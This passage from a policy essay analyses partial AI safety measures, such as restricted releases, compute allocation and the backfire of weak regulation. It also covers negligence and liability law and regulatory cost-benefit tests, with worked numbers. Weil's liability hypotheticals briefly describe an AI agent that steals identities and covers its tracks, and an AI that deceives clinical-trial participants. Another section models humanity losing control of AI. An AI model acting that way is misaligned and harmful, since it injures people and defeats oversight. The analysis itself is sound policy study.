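A developer can also vary the safety tax with the system's capability. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the tax as a curve over capability levels, which can represent both a permanent safety overhead and a problem that researchers solve once. If the tax is high only over a limited range of capability levels, a developer needs a large safety effort in that range and much less beyond it.

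### Whom a restricted release delays

Restricting a release to some users is meant to delay the dangerous ones. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks whether it does. A laboratory has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can choose among four policies:

- Controlled access keeps the model on the company's servers or behind some other gate.
- A defender-first window gives selected defenders an early copy, and the company publishes the weights later.
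- Safeguarded open weights are available to everyone at once, with default protections against misuse.
- Minimally restricted open weights are also available at once, with almost no protections.

The policies affect three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders, such as the many people who maintain open-source software, often don't have these options. Opportunistic attackers act only if access is easy.

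Under controlled access, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of λ a year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If ρ is the rate at which we discount the future, a group's expected discounted time with the capability is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group's discounted time with the capability rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if, and only if, the adversaries find substitutes faster, a result Commey calls access inversion. In the baseline, the restriction slightly favours adversaries, who need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, while defenders need 1.43. With a discount rate of 35 percent, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years of use and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

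Even if sophisticated adversaries can find substitutes, the laboratory may still do better to withhold the model. A release adds capability only for people who would otherwise still lack it. After one year, defenders have about a 50 percent chance of still lacking it and sophisticated adversaries 39 percent, while opportunistic attackers almost certainly still lack it because they don't look for substitutes. If the model is equally useful to everyone, release therefore adds the most capability for opportunistic attackers. Using a simplified version of the mathematical model, Commey shows that faster substitution by sophisticated adversaries always strengthens the case for release, but that if opportunistic misuse is harmful enough, release is never the better choice, however fast the substitution.

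Removable safeguards can also be worth having, because their benefit has no threshold and deterring some attackers is useful even if others get through. Commey assumes that sophisticated users strip the safeguards out. In the baseline, the safeguards still deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, while making the model 13 percent less useful for defence.

A defender-first window is a partial release by both time and users. It gives defenders a head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of that is

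μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so defenders need almost five months on average. The probability is 42 percent for a three-month window, 60 percent for six months and 70 percent for a year, and it never exceeds 72 percent. Each extra month adds less than the one before, so marginal reasoning works for this part of the benefit.

A long window can still do little good if adversaries work much faster than defenders. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window gives defenders a head start only 11 percent of the time, and an endless one would hardly do better. Commey therefore recommends tying the public release to milestones such as tested patches instead of a date. The calculation also leaves out leaks. If each of 100 selected defenders has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance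 of at least one leak is 63 percent. Adding recipients protects more systems but also raises the chance that the restriction ends early for everyone.

When Commey counts all the benefits and harms, a window of 1.72 years ranks first in the baseline, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Controlled access ranks third and minimally restricted weights last. The window is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so its length isn't a recommendation. When adversaries find substitutes more than about 2.2 times as fast as defenders, the best window can be either a few days or almost two years, so the curve can be non-convex. The choice makes very little difference in those cases, because both kinds of window are almost tied with immediate safeguarded release.

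To see how much the ranking depends on the inputs, Commey varied thirteen of them together in 2,048 combinations, first within reference ranges and then within wider ones. The table shows how often each policy came first:

| Policy | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
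| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Within narrower ranges, controlled access came first in 7.7 percent of combinations. An analyst who is less sure of the inputs, and so uses the wider ranges, would therefore find it coming first more than four times as often. These percentages are shares of the combinations within the chosen ranges, not probabilities that a policy is right.

Within the reference ranges, the result depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse and the other benefits of openness than on how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access is the better option in 2.5 percent of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. Its share falls from 31.5 to 6.5 percent as the other benefits of openness go from small to large, and from 25.3 to 12.9 percent as adversaries go from slowest to fastest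 at finding substitutes. The argument that serious adversaries will get the capability anyway is relevant, but it matters less than people who use it tend to suggest.

All the inputs are illustrative, and Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute. The closest evidence is a UK AI Security Institute estimate, cited by Commey, that on cybersecurity tasks the best open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. This estimate compares release dates, which may differ from when each group can use a model. For example, the recommended setup for Kimi K3, a recent open model, is at least 64 specialised chips, so a national laboratory may be able to use it the day it comes out while a small hospital can't use it at all.

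### Dividing computing power

A developer can also partly slow down by moving some computing power to safety research while it continues to build stronger models. The first section used Gan's model of this choice as an example where marginal reasoning works. The model also shows how much a partial measure might reduce risk under certain assumptions.

The model covers the period between an AI that can automate coding and one that outperforms the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with 50 percent of computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. There is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this time. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). Knowledge gained early is worth more because it reduces danger for more of the period.

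Gan limits what customers can lose to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during those 18 months, or about two months' worth. The probability of catastrophe depends on when the developer uses that allowance:

| Share of computing power for safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
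| Twelve steps, starting above a third | 51.0% |

Capability research gets a 50 percent share in every row, so none of these plans delays a more capable system. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-step plan lowers it to 14 percent.

The two-step plan achieves about 95 percent of the reduction that the twelve-step plan does. In this case a developer loses little by adjusting in large steps, as long as the larger step comes first. The two-step plan is also easier for an outsider to check, because the developer changes policy only once, when it has covered 30 percent of the distance to the most capable system.

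The size of the reduction depends on judgments that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These were the 18 months, the 75 percent and a risk of 40 percent if developers had to make a documented case for safety before proceeding. Gan interpreted that requirement as a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research so that this pause would lower the risk to 40 percent. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore assumes that safety research works about as well as the forecasters think, and isn't evidence that it does. Half of the safety knowledge at normal speed also comes without any dedicated computing power, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

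The computing power could also come from capability research. Taking a unit from research removes about 25 percent more danger than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it also delays the finished system and the computing power that customers would then receive. The 63.5 percent threshold in the first section comes from this trade-off.

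That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. It rises above 100 percent if customers give up three times as much in services, or if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of computing power. Capability research should then contribute no matter how much customers can use later. Gan notes that in Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of spending on computing power in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. On those figures, the extra safety research should come out of capability research, although "everything else" includes free users and some safety work. The threshold also depends on how quickly extra services lose their value to customers. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of services. The threshold is 240 percent with the fourth root and 43 percent with a power of three quarters.

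The numbers are therefore little help in deciding who should bear the burden. At the baseline budget, this choice barely affects the risk, because allowing cuts to capability research improves the best plan by less than one percentage point. The difference is larger when customers give up more.

As with dangerous tasks, somebody has to recognise which work counts as safety research. A developer could label capability work as safety research, and real safety research can also make models more capable. Gan tested rules that a regulator sets before knowing how safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capability, the fixed rule comes within 0.3 percentage points of the rule an informed regulator would have chosen from the same list. If it does, the gap can be 5.9 points with the 11.5 percent allowance, even when customers can use all the computing power freed at the end. An informed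 regulator would have known that it could allow more safety research.

### When half a measure is worse than none

As in the earlier example of holding back a model without securing its servers, taking only one of two complementary measures can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. In some theoretical models, a partial measure even increases the danger itself, because people change their behavior in response.

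*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The company makes the system safe to some degree, the specialist can make it safer, and the two share revenue that rises with the final level of safety. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either of them.

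Setting a minimum safety level only for the specialist can lower safety. Suppose the first company and the specialist each receive 2 for every unit of safety in the final product, and adding *a* units costs *a*². Without regulation, each adds one unit and earns 4 − 1 = 3, and the final level is 2. The regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 1.6. If the first company now adds nothing, the specialist must add all 1.6 units, which costs 2.56. It still makes a profit of 0.64, so it stays in business. The first company earns 3.2 instead of 3, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

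This result occurs because the first company moves first and can count on the specialist to make up the shortfall. Laufer and colleagues propose a minimum for both. In the example, if the first company has to reach 1.2 and the final product 2.4, each company adds 1.2 units and earns 3.36. Safety and both profits rise, because without the rule each company ignores the revenue that its safety work brings the other. A strict minimum for the specialist alone would also raise safety here, but a minimum of 2.4 would let the first company leave the specialist with no profit.

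In a numerical example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that setting a minimum safety level for specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, and that adding one for the general-purpose company prevented this. They also treat safety as a single quantity that either company can supply, but a specialist may be unable to remove a dangerous ability built into the original model. A specialist that can't meet the minimum on its own will leave the market, which gives the general-purpose company a reason to do the safety work itself.

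Qi makes a similar claim about mandatory release delays in a preprint that is not peer-reviewed. Qi considers two companies developing competing models whose quality and safety improve over time, where the first to release gets the larger share of the market. A regulator requires each company to wait for a fixed period between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it, and the company can't improve the model during the wait. Qi argues that each company would announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, so the release date would stay the same and the public would get a worse model.

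The equations don't support this. A company that announces first at time a and waits for a period Δ earns

e^(−r(a+Δ)) · v(q(a)) · α

where r is the discount rate, v(q(a)) the value of a model of that quality and α the first company's share of the market. The second company's payoff contains the same factor, e^(−rΔ). It cancels when a company compares going first with going second, so the wait gives neither company a reason to announce earlier. Each would announce when it would otherwise have released, and the public would get the same model a little later.

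In Qi's numerical example, a wait half as long as the original development time lowers welfare from −0.587 to −1.144. If the cancellation is carried through, welfare instead rises slightly, to about −0.576, because an unregulated release does net harm in the example and the wait postpones it. The result therefore does not support the claim that any mandatory delay is worse than no rule.

The assumption that a model is frozen during the wait still matters because it rules out repairs. In the release example, repairing a bad model was worth more than detecting it. Qi acknowledges that a wait would improve quality if developers could keep working, and that a review could be worthwhile if it filtered out bad models. A regulator can allow repairs and then test the repaired version. It can also set a minimum quality for release, as Qi recommends, which lets developers keep working until they reach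 it.

The most general argument of this kind is philosophical. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones. They argue that AI safety measures do harm in the same way if a serious failure is certain, failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, and the measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful. They present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion is very hard to accept.

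The argument doesn't need complete certainty, but it does need a high chance of failure. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year. Without safeguards, the failure comes after one year and does damage of 2. With them, it comes after three years and does damage of 8, unless they prevent it altogether, which has probability p. The safeguards reduce expected damage if

8(1 − p) < 2

so p has to be above 75 percent. If damage can't exceed 4, because by then the worst has happened, 50 percent is enough. The case for safeguards is also better if AI is useful in the meantime. Two more years of use that bring 3 each would make up for the extra damage even if the failure were certain.

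Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible replies into three groups. Optimists think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Supporters of mitigation accept that a failure will come but want to limit the damage. Holists, as the paper calls them, look beyond the first failure, for example to what people would learn from it or to the benefits of AI in the meantime.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that any of these replies succeeds. Safety measures depend on fallible people and physical devices, and the last step towards perfect safety is the hardest, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger could briefly get ahead and lead to a disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that a powerful system could be made almost perfectly safe, but they don't show that failure is nearly certain. In the example, the safeguards are worthwhile even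 if they fall well short of perfection.

The premise that safety measures postpone failure to a more dangerous stage holds only for some measures. It may hold for safeguards that a company treats as permission to build the next, more powerful model. It doesn't hold for a pause in training or a limit on capability, because these keep AI at a less dangerous stage. The argument therefore applies best to safeguards that are good enough to persuade a developer to continue but unlikely to prevent the failure. To rule out that its safeguards are of this kind, a developer has to compare continuing with them both to continuing without them and to stopping at the present level.

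## How courts judge precautions taken or left out

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether a precaution someone left out was worth taking. Under negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and one way to define reasonable care is to compare a precaution's costs and benefits. The best-known version of this comparison comes from a dispute over whether a barge should have had an attendant aboard.

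### The barge without an attendant

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York Harbor with five other barges moored outside it. Men from the tug *Carroll* readjusted its ropes while moving another barge nearby, and soon all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and the barge sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose and had no good excuse for being away.

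The federal judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < PL

This is the total test applied to one precaution, with PL as the benefit. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* that P must therefore be the drop in probability from the precaution. In this case, Hand thought the attendant would not have lowered the chance of a breakaway, because the tug's men would have ignored him. The attendant's value lay in reducing the loss, because he would have called for the pumps.

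Hand didn't put a number on any of the three variables. He reasoned that an accident caused by carelessness was easy to foresee in a crowded wartime harbour, but that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the company should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the attendant had an excuse. He left open whether it needed anyone there at night. The company had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

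### One more precaution, or the best set of precautions

Economists who took up the formula read it as a marginal test. In a 1987 book on tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), William Landes and Richard Posner cited an 1856 English case about a water main that burst in an unusually severe frost. The company had buried its pipes deep enough for ordinary frosts. Fennell's *Accidents and Aggregates* quotes a passage in which Landes and Posner say the court was interested in whether the extra damage prevented would have justified the extra cost of guarding against a severe frost.

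Birger (2015), in *Negligence as Optimization Puzzles*, calls this the marginal approach and contrasts it with an aggregated approach, in which a court works out the best combination of precautions and checks whether the defendant matched it. He reports that almost all economic writers on negligence prefer the marginal approach, as do the drafters of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. The court doesn't need to know the best level of care, which is the usual attraction of marginal reasoning. If the claimant can name one further precaution that would have saved more than it cost, the defendant did too little. In theory, defendants who lose such cases take a little more care each time, until claimants can't name another precaution worth its cost.

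A defendant can't rely on the overall value of its product under either approach. Birger quotes the example of a dialysis machine that keeps a patient alive but gives the patient a shock because of an electrical fault. The court compares the cost of a safer electrical design with the harm from the shocks, and doesn't count the lives the machine saves. Likewise, an AI developer couldn't excuse a missing safeguard by showing that its model does far more good than harm.

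The two approaches can point to different precautions. In *Hendricks v. Peabody*, an Illinois case of 1969, a boy of sixteen dived into a flooded, abandoned mine and hit a hidden shelf of sand. The law professor Mark Grady later made up figures, in dollars, for what the mine's owner could have added:

| Precaution | Cost | Reduction in expected harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeguards | 45,000 | 40,000 | −5,000 |
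| Fence | 14,000 | 30,000 | 16,000 |
| Barricades | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Signs | 1,000 | 25,000 | 24,000 |

Under the marginal approach, the boy can win by naming the fence, the barricades or the signs, and the actual court relied largely on the missing fence. The verdict is right on these figures, but another mine owner who followed it would build a fence and gain 16,000, when signs would have gained 24,000. An owner who already had signs couldn't tell from the table whether to add a fence, because their benefits may overlap. A court using the aggregated approach would have to find out how much they overlap.

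### One fence or several

How much counts as one precaution can also decide who wins the case. Fennell imagines a cricket club with no fence, where a ball flies out at a height of seven feet ten inches and kills a pedestrian. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and saved $1,200 in accident costs, so the club looks negligent if the whole fence counts as one precaution. But the first six feet would have cost $800 and saved $1,100, while the last two, which were needed to stop this ball, would have cost $200 and saved $100.

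If the court treats the eight-foot fence as one unit, the fence passes the total test and the club pays. If the court divides it, a careful club would have stopped at six feet, and a six-foot fence would not have stopped this ball. The club was still negligent because it built no fence, but it pays nothing because its negligence didn't cause the death.

The same could happen with a hold on an AI release. In an earlier example, a 3-month and a 12-month hold both passed the total test, but the extra nine months weren't worth their cost. Suppose a developer releases the model at once, and it causes harm that only the ninth month of testing would have prevented. If the court treats the 12-month hold as one precaution, the hold was worth taking and the developer is liable. If the court divides the hold, the developer isn't liable, because a careful developer would have released the model after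 three months and caused the same harm.

Fennell accepts that six feet is the best height, yet she would let the claimant treat the eight-foot fence as one unit. Her argument builds on Grady's work and concerns clubs that can't be sure what a court will require. Suppose each further foot costs $100, and the sixth foot saves $175 in expected accident losses, the seventh $75 and the eighth $25. If a club pays only for accidents that the best fence would have stopped, building seven feet wastes $100, because the club would already owe nothing at six. Building five feet saves $100 but brings $175 in expected claims, a net loss of $75. The club would therefore rather build too low than too high, even though society loses $75 from a five-foot fence and only $25 from a seven-foot one.

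Making a negligent club pay for the harm from every ball, however high, would give it too strong an incentive to take precautions. With a five-foot fence, it would save $100 but face at least $275 in expected claims.

Grady's rule lies in between. The claimant must name a precaution that would have prevented the accident and that was worth its cost as a whole. Suppose a club has a five-foot fence. Someone hit by a ball that passed just over six feet up can win, because two more feet of fence would have cost $200 and saved $250. If the ball passed just under eight feet up, the claimant can't win, because stopping it would have taken three more feet, which would have cost $300 and saved only $275. Under this rule, stopping at five feet costs the club $150, so it would rather build too high, which is also better for society on these figures.

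The standard seems to change depending on what the defendant did. A club with no fence can lose a case for not building an eight-foot fence, which no careful club would have built, while a club with a six-foot fence wins the same case. Fennell suggests that we can see the standard as fixed at six feet, with a defendant who falls short losing the right to have its omission divided into smaller parts. That seems the better reading, but it makes verdicts a poor guide for everyone else. If a developer loses because it skipped a 12-month hold, its rivals can't conclude that 12 months is the right length.

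### When the more careful party loses

The marginal approach can also fail at its main job, which is telling careful defendants from careless ones. Birger's example is a drug whose benefit per extra dose first falls, then rises sharply past a threshold, until at a still higher dose the drug becomes toxic. If we add the cost of the drug to the harm that remains, the total falls to a low point, climbs, falls again to its lowest point and then climbs for good. (The curve is non-convex, like the security example with two peaks.)

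Abby gives a dose a little above the first low point. A slightly larger dose would have added more cost than benefit, so a court using the marginal approach finds that she took enough care. Ben gives a dose past the threshold but short of the best one. A slightly larger dose would have been worthwhile, so the same court finds him liable, even though he exposed his patient to less risk than Abby did.

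The same thing happens in the security example, where a third unit lowered the net benefit and a sixth raised it. A developer that stopped at 2 units would win its case, while one that stopped at 5 would lose, even though the second developer's net benefit was almost three times as large. Worse, the first developer could make itself liable by adding three units.

Courts could solve this problem by letting the claimant name a large step. Against the developer at 2 units, the claimant would name the jump to 6, which adds 160. Claimants would also need to name complementary measures together, because a claimant who named only the hold or only the server locks would lose. Birger agrees that courts could look at jumps, but points out that they would then need much of the information that the marginal approach was supposed to spare them.

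Large steps don't help with Birger's other drug, where the best dose comes first and a second, worse low point comes later. Suppose a simple safeguard costs 5 and leaves an expected harm of 10. A developer instead starts on an elaborate system, which has cost 12 so far and leaves an expected harm of 9. Finishing it would cost another 3 and cut the harm to 2. The simple safeguard was the better plan at the outset, with a total of 15 against 17. But the 12 has already been spent, so it is now worth spending 3 more to prevent 7 in harm.

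Under the marginal approach, the developer is liable if it doesn't finish, while a rival that chose the simple safeguard owes nothing, even though its system is a little more dangerous. Developers who expect this have a reason not to start anything beyond the minimum. Under the aggregated approach, neither is liable. The developer's system is already safer than the best plan required, so the developer has no legal reason to spend the last 3. Birger objects that, where sunk costs are involved, a court using the aggregated approach can overlook the best thing to do now because it compares the defendant with the best plan from the beginning.

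He also thinks that courts can't apply the aggregated approach. They would need to know the costs and effects of every combination of precautions, but they mostly know what the two sides choose to tell them. John Brown, who built one of the first economic models of negligence, remarked that judges would have to be engineers.

Birger concludes that no single version of the test suits every case, and that courts should choose how far back to look and how many alternatives to consider together according to the kind of precaution. His examples support this, but a developer deciding today whether to finish its elaborate system wouldn't know which version a court will apply.

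### Whether judges use the formula

Judges may do very little of this arithmetic. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found that Hand mentioned his test in only eleven opinions, all between 1938 and 1949, and didn't use it to settle negligence in any of them. From 1947 to July 2002, American courts cited *Carroll Towing* 150 times, fewer than three times a year, and 25 of those citations came from the federal appeals court that Posner had joined as a judge. Citing the case doesn't mean that a judge applied the formula, and the formula doesn't appear in standard jury instructions, with one limited exception.

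Posner holds that judges were weighing risks against costs long before Hand wrote the comparison as algebra. Counting citations can't refute that, but Wright also relies on studies of the reasoning in court opinions, which found little sign of the comparison even where judges might have made it without naming it. He thinks judges apply ideas of justice instead. Most people believe that you may not expose others to a substantial risk purely for your own profit, even if your profit is larger than their expected loss. The law also doesn't treat someone who is hurt attempting a dangerous rescue as careless just because the odds were poor. Wright's counts are more than twenty years old, and Weil considers the formula influential in legal practice as well as in law schools.

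Fennell's cricket club comes from a real case, *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a ball struck a woman just outside her home. As Weil recounts, Lord Reid considered how likely such an injury was and how serious it might be, but refused to take into account how hard it would be to prevent. If people couldn't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, he wrote, they shouldn't play there at all. The club won because he judged the risk extremely small.

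A judge who thought about an AI release in this way would disregard the cost of delaying it. The developer's own cost-benefit analysis would be no defence and might hurt its case. Wright notes that companies often have to pay punitive damages when people think the companies knowingly put others at substantial risk for their own gain.

### Whether to release at all

Lord Reid was prepared to say that the club should not play there. Courts rarely go that far, according to Weil (2025) in *The case for AI liability*. When the driver of an SUV runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding. It doesn't consider whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether a company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices, not whether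 it was reasonable to develop a system with certain high-level features, given how little anyone knew about making it safe.

This is Weil's prediction and isn't based on decided AI cases. If he is right, negligence law would seldom apply to the largest discrete measures. Holding back a release is like not making the trip, and choosing an architecture is like choosing the car. A new training method isn't well established until several developers use it, so no developer would be negligent for not being the first to use it. Courts would mostly examine the filters and tests around a finished model.

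Courts have practical reasons to keep the inquiry narrow. A judge can't easily tell what a car trip was worth to the driver. The benefits of a business decision are easier to express in money, but Posner didn't expect courts to make broad comparisons there either. In his example, a court can compare the cost of air brakes on trains with the accidents they would prevent, but it shouldn't try to determine whether canals would have carried the same goods more safely.

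Weil also describes an example by David Gilo and Ehud Guttel in which a company stays small to avoid a precaution. A factory can eliminate its pollution by raising its smokestack, which costs $120 at any level of output. At low output it makes $1,000 in profit and does $110 of harm, so the smokestack isn't worth raising and the factory owes nothing. At high output it would make $1,100 and do $130 of harm, so it would have to raise the smokestack and would be left with $980. It therefore keeps output low. Society gets $890 from low output, after subtracting the harm, but would get $980 from high output with the taller smokestack.

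A new training method has the same kind of fixed cost. A developer might keep a model's use just below the level at which a court would expect it to use the method, even if wider use of a safer model would be better for everyone.

### Strict liability and its limits

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so courts don't have to decide whether the fence is one unit or several. The cricket club would pay for injuries whatever the fence's height, so it would compare the $200 cost of the last two feet with the $100 they save, and stop at six feet. The factory would expand and raise its smokestack. An AI developer would have a reason to consider architectures and delays as well as filters, because they would all affect how much it expected to pay.

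Strict liability would also help a claimant who can't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user couldn't have known, and the victims may not be able to name a specific precaution. Under a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be unlawful for a human and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

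Weil argues for strict liability mainly in cases of harm to people who have no dealings with the company. For harm to customers, he would generally keep a negligence test based on Hand's formula, because customers chose the transaction and can take precautions themselves.

A company can't pay more than it has, so the largest possible losses barely affect its decisions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for those risks when they cause a smaller harm. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive another $20 million in punitive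 damages.

The extra award is 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to approve such high multiples. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness, so judges or legislators would have to change the law. The award also depends directly on the 0.2 percent figure. If the true figure is 0.02 percent, the right total is $200 million.

Even with the right percentage, the scheme charges developers for the full risk only if a smaller accident is certain to come first. If one in ten such deployments leads to a lawsuit of this kind, a developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if warning accidents are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are.

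His essay is a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who gave liability a smaller role. As Weil presents their view, tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules for advanced AI. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms, think it may change too slowly, and worry that some developers would irrationally press ahead no matter how much they might have to pay. Weil responds that legislators could set the liability rules in advance. He adds that regulators have to estimate the same risks as juries, but earlier, before anyone has learned about the system from a failure.

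They also worry that strict liability could hinder innovation. Weil answers that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. That is true if the developer receives all the benefits. Suppose a release is worth 6 to the developer and 4 to other people, and has an expected harm of 7. Society would gain 3, but under strict liability the developer would lose 1, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, a developer that had taken the usual precautions would release the model whether the expected harm was 7 or 20. Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit other people, which would require someone to identify those kinds.

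For developers who might gamble anyway, he suggests compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. The insurer would have to judge the release as a whole before it happened, without any record of AI catastrophes to base its price on.

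## How regulators price one-off safety requirements

Courts examine a precaution after an accident, but regulators have to decide beforehand for a whole industry, and often have to publish their calculations. Many of the requirements they consider are discrete, such as adding a vent to every reactor of a certain design.

### Comparing whole options under Circular A-4

US government agencies follow guidance called Circular A-4 when they estimate the costs and benefits of a major rule. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued it in 2003, replaced it in November 2023 and later reinstated the 2003 version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* and the policy scholar Susan Dudley date the reinstatement to February 2025. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates it to January, probably because the president ordered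 the change on January 31. The 2003 version was in force when Cordes argued for a revision in February 2026.

If a requirement can be stricter or looser, the 2003 text tells agencies that they should normally analyse at least one stricter and one looser version than the one they prefer, and compare the extra benefits and costs of each step (the incremental test). The circular also warns that a ratio of benefits to costs doesn't show which option has the highest net benefit.

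For a rule with several parts, the analyst should calculate the net benefit with and without each part. This works for complementary measures like the hold and the server locks, but it can mislead when measures overlap. Suppose two filters cost 4 each and either one alone would prevent a harm of 10. With both in place, each looks useless because the other already prevents the harm, but cutting both would leave the harm unprevented. It is safer to cut one filter and recalculate before deciding whether to cut the other.

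The discount rate matters more for catastrophic risk. The 2003 version of the circular has agencies report results at 3 and 7 percent a year, while the 2023 version used 2 percent. Preventing a $1 billion loss a century from now is worth $138 million today at 2 percent, $52 million at 3 percent and just over $1 million at 7 percent. Two agencies that agreed completely about a long-term AI risk could still reach opposite conclusions if they used different versions.

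### The backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own rule for changes to reactors that are already licensed, which it calls backfits. A backfit must first substantially increase the protection of the public, and that increase must then justify the costs of the change.

The second condition is the total test. The first is an additional requirement, because the NRC would not ordinarily order a change with a small benefit, however little it costs. A change that cost $1,000 and prevented $10,000 of expected harm could fail the first condition. This spares plants many minor orders, but rejecting a hundred such changes could add up to a serious loss.

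If the NRC finds that a plant needs a change to provide adequate protection, it must order the change without considering the cost. It is supposed to make this finding independently of the cost-benefit analysis, and not use it to justify a change whose costs turn out to exceed the benefits.

The rule may change. In May 2025 an executive order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and called for strict limits on when the agency can require design changes after construction has begun.

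### The vents after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactor cores melted, and operators struggled to release the pressure inside the containments, the shells built to keep radioactive material in. A year later the NRC ordered 31 American reactors with the same or a similar type of containment to install reliable vents. The vents were meant to help prevent a meltdown, and the order didn't require them to work during one.

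The staff asked the commissioners whether to go further in NRC's *Consideration of Additional Requirements for Containment Venting Systems for Boiling Water Reactors* (2012), also known as SECY-12-0157. There were four options:

- Keep to the vents already on order.
- Require vents that also work during a meltdown, at about $2 million a reactor.
- Require vents of that kind with a filter to catch most of the radioactive material, at about $15 million a reactor.
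- Set a performance standard and let each plant work out how to meet it, which would take several years longer.

An enclosure to the paper, NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, contains the sums for the second and third options. The staff assumed that each reactor would have a relevant accident once in 50,000 years. Across 31 reactors with 25 years left to run, that is about a 1.5 percent chance of at least one. They simulated how much radiation the people within 50 miles would receive, and found that the stronger vent would lower the expected dose by 4.3 person-rem a year (one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person). They valued each person-rem at $2,000, a figure that the NRC had derived in 1995 from a value of $3 million for a statistical life. At a 3 percent discount rate, the health benefit over 25 years is

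4.3 × 2,000 × (1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) / 0.03 ≈ $150,000

The last part of the formula, about 17.6, turns a yearly benefit into a single sum today. The other benefits follow in the same way:

| Per reactor, in thousands of dollars | Stronger vent | Filtered vent |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 150 | 290 |
| Workers' health | 11 | 19 |
| Property outside the plant | 348 | 600 |
| Property at the plant | 268 | 430 |
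| Total benefit | 777 | 1,339 |
| Total cost | 2,027 | 16,127 |
| Net benefit | −1,250 | −14,788 |

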